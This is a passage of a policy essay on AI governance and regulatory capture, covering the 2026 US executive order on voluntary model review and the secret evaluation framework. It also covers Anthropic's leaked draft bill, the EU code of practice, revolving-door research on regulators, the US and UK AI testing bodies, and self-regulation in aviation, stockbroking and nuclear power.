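The White House invited company leaders to a ceremony on May 21. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar, spoke with Trump between the evening before and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Sacks had reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become compulsory, slow American companies down and help China. Trump told reporters he didn't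 want to get in the way of America's lead.

The order came back within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, with reviving it alongside Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off an order forever. Trump signed on June 2. The review period was now up to 30 days, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text nearly identical to the leaked draft.

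Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. It also reports that he and an official at the National Economic Council pushed for the language against licensing. But that language was already in the May draft, so at most they protected it in June. The 30-day period is the objectors' clearest win.

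There were respectable arguments for shortening the review period from 90 days to 30. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their models (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer' in US AI order* (2026)). This matters a lot in a voluntary scheme, since a 30-day review that companies accept is more useful than a 90-day review that they skip. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the draft, and Frazier had earlier proposed something similar. But they concede that 90 days is a serious delay in a fast race and that the government's testing centre might not keep up. They cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the centre would have about six models under review at any time if each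 review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. However, 90 days was a maximum, so the testers could have finished early.

How the administration chose the number is less reassuring. According to WIRED, Trump approved the order because he felt 30 days had enough industry support. That support is a reason to think companies would cooperate, but it doesn't show that anyone can find a model's serious flaws in that time. The people who wanted a longer review also had no chance to respond to Sacks's phone calls, which one official said he made without telling anybody.

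The evidence of influence is strong, but it doesn't fully establish capture. Trump disliked regulation before anyone called him, and an unnamed source told Axios that this dislike was the main reason for the delay. More than 60 conservative figures, including Steve Bannon, had pressed him unsuccessfully for compulsory testing. Some of the largest companies wanted an order, so it would be more accurate to say that one part of the industry won a concession than that the industry wrote the policy.

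### The framework nobody else could read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the details of the voluntary scheme. On August 4, 2026, the White House showed the resulting framework to staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. Companies that were not at the meeting did not know what the framework contained.

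Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing the hacking tests or the threshold at which a model falls under the scheme might help an attacker or let a developer aim just below it. The order classified both, but not the framework as a whole. When Axios raised this for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

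The publicly known details of the framework come from leaks. People briefed on the meeting told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It does not cover open-weight models.

The exclusion of open models most needs explaining. A company can withdraw or restrict a closed model after discovering a danger, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied, so testing before release matters more for an open model. The best argument for the exclusion is that open models trail closed ones, so testers will usually have seen similar abilities already. Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models, had staff at the meeting, and Huang had been in Washington the week before. These facts don't establish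 that Nvidia influenced the exclusion. Axios described the framework as already complete when the companies saw it, and without earlier drafts outsiders can't tell who asked for the exclusion, or whether officials wanted it anyway.

Secrecy makes it almost impossible for outsiders to tell capture from persuasion, because they can't see what changed or check the reasons. It also gives the companies that take part in the discussions an advantage over smaller competitors, who can't tell whether the models they are building will fall under the scheme. This advantage is closer to Stigler's version of capture than anything in the executive order, even if no company asked for it.

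The companies' presence also did not make the rules precise. In September, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or which models the rules covered. One source summed up the definition of that last category as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". The framework also had no standard for reporting incidents to the public, even after that summer's break-ins.

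### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described the bill and the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the bill:

- the evaluators who check AI developers would not need a licence
- the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk
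- federal law would override some state AI laws.

Safety advocates said this was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

Amodei had called for regulation modeled on aviation, in which a manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before an airliner carries passengers. The court test in the leaked bill would instead require the government to prove its case, largely with information that the developer holds. The word "imminent" makes this harder still, because a model that could teach someone to make a biological weapon is dangerous long before anybody tries, and a judge might reasonably question whether any harm is imminent.

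Anthropic also had a good reason to want a judge involved. In February 2026 the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military use of its models, and a federal court blocked this as retaliation for protected speech (PPC Land). In June, Forlini writes, the government effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market by placing them under export controls. A company with this history can sincerely believe that officials should have to justify themselves to a court. But the rules could require the government to give reasons and face a quick appeal without making it first prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

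A company's draft bill is an attempt at agenda-setting. It cannot be capture as Wei and colleagues define it, because it isn't yet anyone's policy. Whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else has to argue against, and busy congressional offices may be glad of a finished text. Sending a draft to lawmakers is ordinary, and campaign groups do it too. The trouble, as Wiblin complained, was that Anthropic circulated this one in confidence. Once critics could read the bill, they found a problem that Anthropic acknowledged within days. They could have found it much earlier if Anthropic had published the text.

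### Europe's code of practice

The European Union did more of its drafting in public. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice spells out how they can meet them. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting for the European Commission's AI Office, with nearly a thousand participants, including people from companies, universities and civil society. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final code in July 2025.

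Everyone could send written comments, but the companies that build the models also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, objected in April 2025 that this was privileged access. One reason for the workshops was that these companies would have to carry out the measures and knew whether they were workable. Civil society groups had no comparable chance to respond to what the companies said in them.

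The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider, and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested. The final code names four risks that companies must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also tells companies to consider risks to fundamental rights, which include discrimination, when they look for other serious risks.

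The change suited the companies, but that doesn't show they caused it. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced abilities of general-purpose models, and a crude hiring program can discriminate as badly as a frontier model, so an independent lawyer might also have concluded that discrimination doesn't fit the definition. Attributing the change to the companies would require knowing what they said in the workshops and whether the chairs already favored it.

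The outcome also didn't suit every company. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went far beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. Industry influence is easier to see in the Act itself. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to widen its exemption for open models and to raise the computing power at which a model counts as advanced. One added that 77 percent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

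### In defence of letting companies in

Rules written without consulting the people who build the models can require the impossible. For example, a legislator might reasonably want developers to prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, but Rost notes that testing cannot prove this. An engineer would point this out early, and the legislator could then ask for something achievable, such as a particular set of tests with a safety margin.

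The same meeting may also do harm. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials with experience fighting cybercrime. The former officials offered "genuinely helpful information" mixed with things that served the company's goals. A committee can't get the helpful information without the self-serving material, but it can invite someone who can tell them apart.

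Some companies have supported rules that bind them. Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 before it became law, though the law mainly requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which Anthropic already had. The same former staffer said that big companies back regulation partly because they already do what it requires, so it costs them little and forces their competitors to do as much. That may well be part of the motive, but the public gains if competitors have to do it too. It becomes a problem if legislators treat what the leading companies already do as the most they can require.

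The companies' involvement is probably most useful when they disagree. In May 2026 OpenAI supported an order that Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed, and a regulator that heard both sides could have learned from the disagreement, as Krishna and Morgan's model of opposing experts suggests. OpenAI could have said whether a 90-day review would have delayed its releases, and it had the records to support its answer. To benefit from such disagreements, the government has to ask the companies the same question and let each see the others' answers, which it cannot do when one of them settles the matter by phone.

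## Can government hire the expertise it needs without being captured?

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI, its centre for testing frontier models. According to The Washington Post, as summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over military use of its models. One source said that some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance.

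The Commerce Department's version was milder. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to move in a different direction. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a new director might well still be onboarding on his fourth day. Only the Post's anonymous sources gave a reason for the change.

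Burns's past made him useful but also gave him a conflict of interest. He had seen from the inside how two companies tested by the centre build their models. He would also have been judging the work of recent colleagues while their company was in a legal dispute with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Giving up the stock removed his financial stake, but not any loyalty he may have felt.

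A rule against conflicts of interest would apply to anyone who had recently left a company the centre tests. The reported objection was specifically to Anthropic, and nobody seems to have minded Burns's time at OpenAI. The National Security Agency was meanwhile using Anthropic's newest model, according to a report Mitchell cites. So political rivalry explains the removal better than a general worry about conflicts. Officials may still have thought the lawsuit made Anthropic a special case, much as a court would hesitate over a judge who had just worked for one of the parties. They could have shown this by publishing a rule and applying it to recent employees of friendlier companies.

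Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and had no such ties. He left after three months, and a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who heads the centre's parent institute, became acting director. Researchers considering leaving a company for government will have noticed that Burns gave up his shares and served four days.

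### What does the revolving door do to regulators?

The main worry about the revolving door, the movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that oversee it, is how officials behave before they leave. An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, which economists call the rent-seeking hypothesis. But companies also want to hire people who know the rules and the technology well, which gives an ambitious official a reason to do demanding work and be seen doing it. This is the human capital hypothesis. How officials behave depends largely on whether the employer is paying for skill or for connections.

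deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both ideas on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

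SEC lawyers who went on to firms that specialise in defending clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had won 28 percent higher damages than those who joined a median firm. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7 percent more likely in their cases. This fits the human capital hypothesis. But on some measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers bound for specialist firms if they worked in Washington, where they had more access to senior SEC officials, or if they joined firms with many former SEC staff.

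Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, calls the study by deHaan and colleagues creative but thinks it is too limited to support meaningful conclusions. One serious limitation, which deHaan and colleagues acknowledge, is that their data include only cases the SEC filed, so they would miss a lawyer who dropped an investigation as a favor to a future employer. An AI tester could do a similar hidden favor by not running a test.

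Some AI testing resembles the SEC lawyers' work. At the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies leads a team that tries to break through models' safeguards. The team got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking tips after about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Companies need people with this skill, so failing would not help anyone on the team get a job. But the SEC's lawyers left for defence firms, which lose nothing when the SEC enforces the law aggressively and may even gain clients. An AI tester's likeliest private employer is a company whose models the tester has examined. That company will want to know about a flaw but would rather not see it in the news, so the tester's career may benefit most from searching hard and reporting quietly.

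*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms, mostly law firms, that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, so an examiner who would otherwise have granted 50 of a firm's applications would have granted 56 to 59.

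The examiners might have liked those firms already, or the firms might have hired them out of gratitude. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer, assuming that people look for work in a particular place. Examiners granted those firms 6.2 to 11 percent more patents too, and the favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents granted to future employers also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through. This pattern doesn't require a bargain, since it would also appear if examiners merely avoided annoying possible employers.

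A patent examiner largely decides alone, because supervisors have little time to check, and granting a patent directly benefits the firm that might hire the examiner. AI testers in the United States and Britain work in teams and cannot approve or block a model, so they can do less to favour a future employer. If a government let its testers decide whether a company may release a model, their position would be much closer to that of patent examiners. Bias would also be harder to detect among AI testers. Tabakovic and Wollmann needed a million decisions to find it among patent examiners, whereas the American centre had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026.

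*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 35,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators to study when staff move, rather than what they decide. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of the pattern expected if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues suggest that strict or complicated rules make the people who understand them more valuable, so regulators may have a reason to favor complexity. They admit that totals like these can't rule out favors in individual cases.

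Their findings about who leaves are probably more useful for AI. Regulators lost more staff to industry in boom years, and the best-educated stayed for the shortest time. Of those who started in 1988, 88 percent stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. A government AI centre is hiring from a small group of highly educated people during a boom in demand for them, so it should expect to lose them quickly even if none of them ever does a company a favor.

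Newer evidence also weighs against the reassuring result on the SEC. Senior federal officials may not contact their former agency on an employer's behalf for a year after leaving, but until 2013 the SEC's staff were exempt. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found that when the ban began to apply, SEC attorneys senior enough to be covered increased their enforcement. Since the ban made them less attractive to private employers, this suggests that the hope of private jobs had been holding them back.

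These studies mostly concern people leaving government, but the objection to Burns was about where he came from. deHaan and colleagues also compared SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms with other SEC lawyers and found no systematic difference in their case outcomes. The sample was small, with 195 lawyer-case pairs. Former defence lawyers also have not usually spent years among people who share a view of where their technology is heading, so the comparison provides little evidence about cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's outlook.

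### The American centre and the British institute

The U.S. and British governments have both tried to build their own expertise, but with very different amounts of money. The figures below come mainly from the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), The New York Times and the British institute's own pages.

| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute |
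|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| Staff | Fewer than the British institute | About 100 |
| Pay | Federal hiring rules apply | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), more for senior leaders |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Access before release | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by agreement |
| Publication | Reportedly told to stop in June 2026 | Publishes research but keeps much of it private |

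The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the American centre's operating budget somewhat higher, at $15 million. It estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan, which is roughly what Britain already spends on its institute. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

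Britain's AI Security Institute recruits heavily from frontier AI companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and it also lists research leaders who have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute has still found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days later. This record is good evidence that former company staff can do critical work in public, although outsiders can't compare the published findings with those the institute shares only with companies and certain government agencies.

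The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute says on its website that it has "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development. Both may be true if companies explain their general methods and withhold the details. The companies decide what to share, because the institute has no legal right to any of this information. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that in 2026 a House of Commons committee listed the lack of powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

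The committee recommended giving those powers to a separate regulator rather than the institute. The regulator could demand independent verification and halt dangerous work, while the institute would supply technical evidence and ministers would decide how much risk to accept. One advantage, given the patent study's findings, is that technical staff, who are the most likely to take jobs at the companies, would not be the ones granting permission. The regulator would still need enough technical staff of its own to recognize weak evidence from the institute.

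The institute also takes some money from the companies. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, and Microsoft contributed too, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project supports research on keeping AI systems under control, so OpenAI isn't paying for tests of its own models, and the sum is small beside the institute's budget. Still, it would be better if a body that tests OpenAI's models didn't have to hope that OpenAI will renew a donation.

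The American centre faces more pressure from its own government. On October 12, 2026, The Information reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

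Supporters of the change say it could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because the centre has been easy to ignore. The White House did not name it among the agencies involved when announcing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Nobody has produced an altered finding, but the fear is reasonable after technology executives and investors helped to delay May's executive order. A centre that answers to the White House is easier for them to reach. Its staff would also gain connections that companies pay for, and deHaan and colleagues saw signs of leniency among well-connected lawyers in Washington.

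Publication would help outsiders notice if anybody softened a finding. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the centre had orders to stop publishing its test results. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, then asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised the centre for exposing security flaws in Chinese models. The National Security Agency has plenty of expertise and helps to run the hacking tests under that month's executive order, but those tests are classified, so the public can't learn from them either.

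In November the centre was still not publishing, according to Associated Press, although NIST, its parent institute, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the Journal's report. One listing doesn't prove a policy, but if the centre is allowed to publish the faults of Chinese models and not those of American ones, its reports will serve as advertising for American companies. Its official duties already partly serve those companies, since they include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

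### What do the safeguards cost?

Governments have several ways to limit conflicts of interest among employees who come from industry or may go there, but nearly all of these measures also discourage some people worth hiring.

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the British institute, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after taking the job. Selling keeps an official from profiting from lenient rules, but it can be extremely expensive when a company's value is rising as fast as Anthropic's. Hogarth told The New York Times that he had a mortgage and that it "wasn't a trivial decision at all". Divestment mostly deters people who hold a lot of shares and expect them to rise, including many of the researchers who know frontier models best. A government could reduce this deterrent by letting recruits move their money into a broad investment fund without an immediate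 tax bill, though they would still forgo any later gains in the company's shares.

Recusal, or stepping aside from particular decisions, is much less of a burden on the official. It prevents people from judging a former employer, and American ethics law also requires it while an official is negotiating for a new job (Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*). Few people would turn down a post because of it, but it makes the agency's work harder. The American centre tests models from five big companies, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, so a director who had worked at two of them, as Burns had, would have to sit out a large part of the job. The agency would also lose its best-informed person on those models. A narrower rule would let former employees suggest questions for their old company, while somebody else judges the answers.

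Cooling-off periods restrict what officials may do after they leave. The American one-year ban applies to senior staff, defined by a salary threshold that was $172,400 in 2021. It prevents them from lobbying their former colleagues but not from joining a company their agency oversees. A senior scientist could leave the centre for Anthropic and spend the year helping it prepare for the centre's tests, as long as other people handled communication with the centre.

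Officials also avoid the ban by keeping their pay below the threshold that triggers it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined federal payroll records and found clusters of staff just below the threshold in 33 agencies. In those agencies, 49 percent of regulators responded to the threshold, giving up 7.4 percent of their potential pay to avoid the ban. The researchers estimate from their model that extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency across the federal government by only 0.5 percent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 percent.

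A ban on working for any frontier company would be harder to evade. It would also burden AI researchers much more than most officials, because a year away from frontier models is a long time and nearly every job that uses their skills is at a company the ban would cover. It would hardly affect academics on leave and people near retirement. Tabakovic and Wollmann's results are the best argument for such a ban, but they warn that it could keep talented people from joining at all, and that the hope of a better job may also make officials work harder.

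Higher pay makes recruitment easier. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team* lists a top-level salary of £145,000, which combines a base of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395, outside the usual pay framework. Federal hiring rules in the United States make it difficult to recruit technical staff quickly and keep them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Better pay weakens the temptation to please a future employer, but no likely government salary will remove it. Many of the British institute's staff turned down packages worth millions, and patent examiners showed favoritism even when moving to a law firm meant a raise from roughly $100,000 a year to perhaps $160,000.

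People who accept such a large pay cut are probably not motivated mainly by money, which is some protection against capture. But low pay favors recruits who are already rich, often from AI shares, and those who feel strongly enough about AI to accept it. A government that wants a wider range of opinion among its experts should pay more, even if it can fill its posts at lower salaries.

Access to public computing power protects a government body's independence without deterring recruits. The AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing equipment worth more than £1.5 billion. Its staff can run experiments on open models without asking a company for machines, and can gain some of the practical experience otherwise available only in industry. Good equipment also attracts researchers who wouldn't come for the salary alone. Staff still depend on the company for a closed model's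 weights and training records.

### Staff on loan and the money behind them

A secondment lets an expert work for government temporarily and then return to their old job, so it appeals to people who would never give up a professorship for a short government post. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows agencies to borrow specialists from universities and think tanks, which usually keep paying them. The drawback of secondments is that the experts know who their next employer will be. This is a minor conflict of interest for a chemist from a university but a serious one for an engineer from OpenAI.

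Critics say that AI investors have used this law to place allies in government. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the case of Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. While serving in the Biden White House, Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. At the time, almost all of CSET's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Most of the foundation's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.

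Buchanan helped design the restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that borrowed AI staff might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations’ funders and not the American people". He also accused large AI companies of using these staff to pursue an anti-competitive agenda.

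Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken his orders only from Biden and senior White House officials. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The documents support him on one point, the source of his pay, which the phrase "philanthropy-funded staff" obscures. Georgetown paid his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers paid for his work in the White House.

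The evidence for Cruz's stronger charge is thin. Anthropic later defended the chip restrictions, but that doesn't show it had any role in creating them, and people with no stake in Anthropic also support them on national security grounds. The weaker worry about funders is more plausible. The Washington Examiner notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. A foundation can influence government without instructing anyone if it funds the institution where government looks for experts. Other views may then be scarce in government because nobody paid for people who hold them to become experts.

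In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. If Anthropic does well, he no longer gains personally, but the charity has more to give away. Agencies that borrow staff could ask who mainly funds the lending institution as well as what the recruit owns, and could borrow from institutions with different funders. Disclosing this would deter hardly anyone, since the grants are mostly public already.

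## How has self-regulation worked in other industries and in AI?

Governments that can't hire enough experts have often let an industry do part of its own oversight. American aviation, stockbroking and nuclear power have all worked this way for decades, with very different results.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. At Boeing, a unit of employees decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design met the agency's rules, though Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. The FAA could have its own engineers check any item, but it had too few to check many. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the checking itself.

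According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

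The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes information about MCAS that Boeing had but the FAA lacked. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. Boeing later made MCAS much stronger, and the FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about that change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual.

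Boeing had a reason to keep MCAS obscure. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of up to $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. The employees who were supposed to resist such motives were in a weak position. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

A panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, to judge Boeing's work on it. The FAA also made a serious mistake after the first crash. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying, even though its own analysts estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed.

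The same system of delegation had certified airliners through decades in which American flying became extraordinarily safe, so company staff can sometimes check their own products. Delegation failed with the MAX because the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it which parts were new and dangerous, and so could not decide sensibly which ones to review itself. The ceilings discussed earlier, which let a company decide within limits, have the same weakness if the regulator has to ask the company where to set them. When Congress changed the law in December 2020, it kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say over which employees could represent the agency.

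### Stockbrokers and FINRA

Every American brokerage that deals with the public must join FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine them or ban people from the industry. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. FINRA can make minor rule changes at a speed most legislatures could not match. These changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

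FINRA gets most of its operating revenue from the firms it regulates. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* reports that regulatory fees on member firms made up $958.8 million of FINRA's $1.62 billion in operating revenue in 2024. FINRA still punishes firms and individuals. In 2012, it brought 1,541 disciplinary actions, expelled 30 firms and barred 294 individuals.

The law professor Andrew Tuch examined whether FINRA was sparing investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and on selling shares. FINRA's rules cover them as well as the brokers who deal with ordinary savers. Tuch reviewed its disciplinary cases from January 2008 to June 2013, a period that includes the financial crisis. According to Tech Trenches' summary, he found that FINRA had sanctioned 18 investment bankers, none of them for work on a public merger or a registered offering of securities.

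A low count could also mean that large corporate clients hire lawyers instead of complaining to FINRA, or that there was little to punish. But it is hard to believe that FINRA had nothing to act on in five and a half years of public mergers and offerings, in the middle of a financial crisis. Morrison and Wilhelm (2015) call Tuch's conclusions contestable in a reply that looks at how investment banking's professional standards arose. Despite the low count, Tuch (2014), in *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*, wants to keep self-regulation and improve it, because it can impose finer rules than the alternatives.

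Critics have also found FINRA lenient towards brokers. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA did not apply the label to any firm. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises firms that litigate over securities, found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

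The worst failure happened under FINRA's predecessor, which both ran and policed the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that for many heavily traded shares the dealers almost never used odd eighths. The gap between the buying and selling price was therefore at least 25 cents instead of 12.5. A customer who bought and sold 1,000 shares paid at least $250 when it might have cost $125. The SEC later made the organisation put more outsiders on its board.

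Christie and Schultz could discover this because researchers had access to Nasdaq's quotes. FINRA also hears from customers who have lost money. Self-regulation in finance seems to work best where outsiders can see the harm and complain about it, but they can't see an AI company's internal tests and logs.

### Nuclear operators and INPO

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The fullest study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

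INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other operators, so the inspectors know the work and learn things they can use at their own plants. INPO grades each plant and keeps the grade from the public, but the chief executives hear one another's results at a private annual meeting. A poor grade also raises a plant's insurance premiums.

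Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well operators run their plants, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one or fewer by the late 1990s. INPO was only partly responsible, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. But Rees and many others judge INPO a success, and it is the best example supporters of self-regulation have.

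INPO also relied heavily on the regulator. It spent years criticising the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, who did little in response. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then wrote to the owner's board blaming senior management, and the company's top executives soon left. Neither body caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

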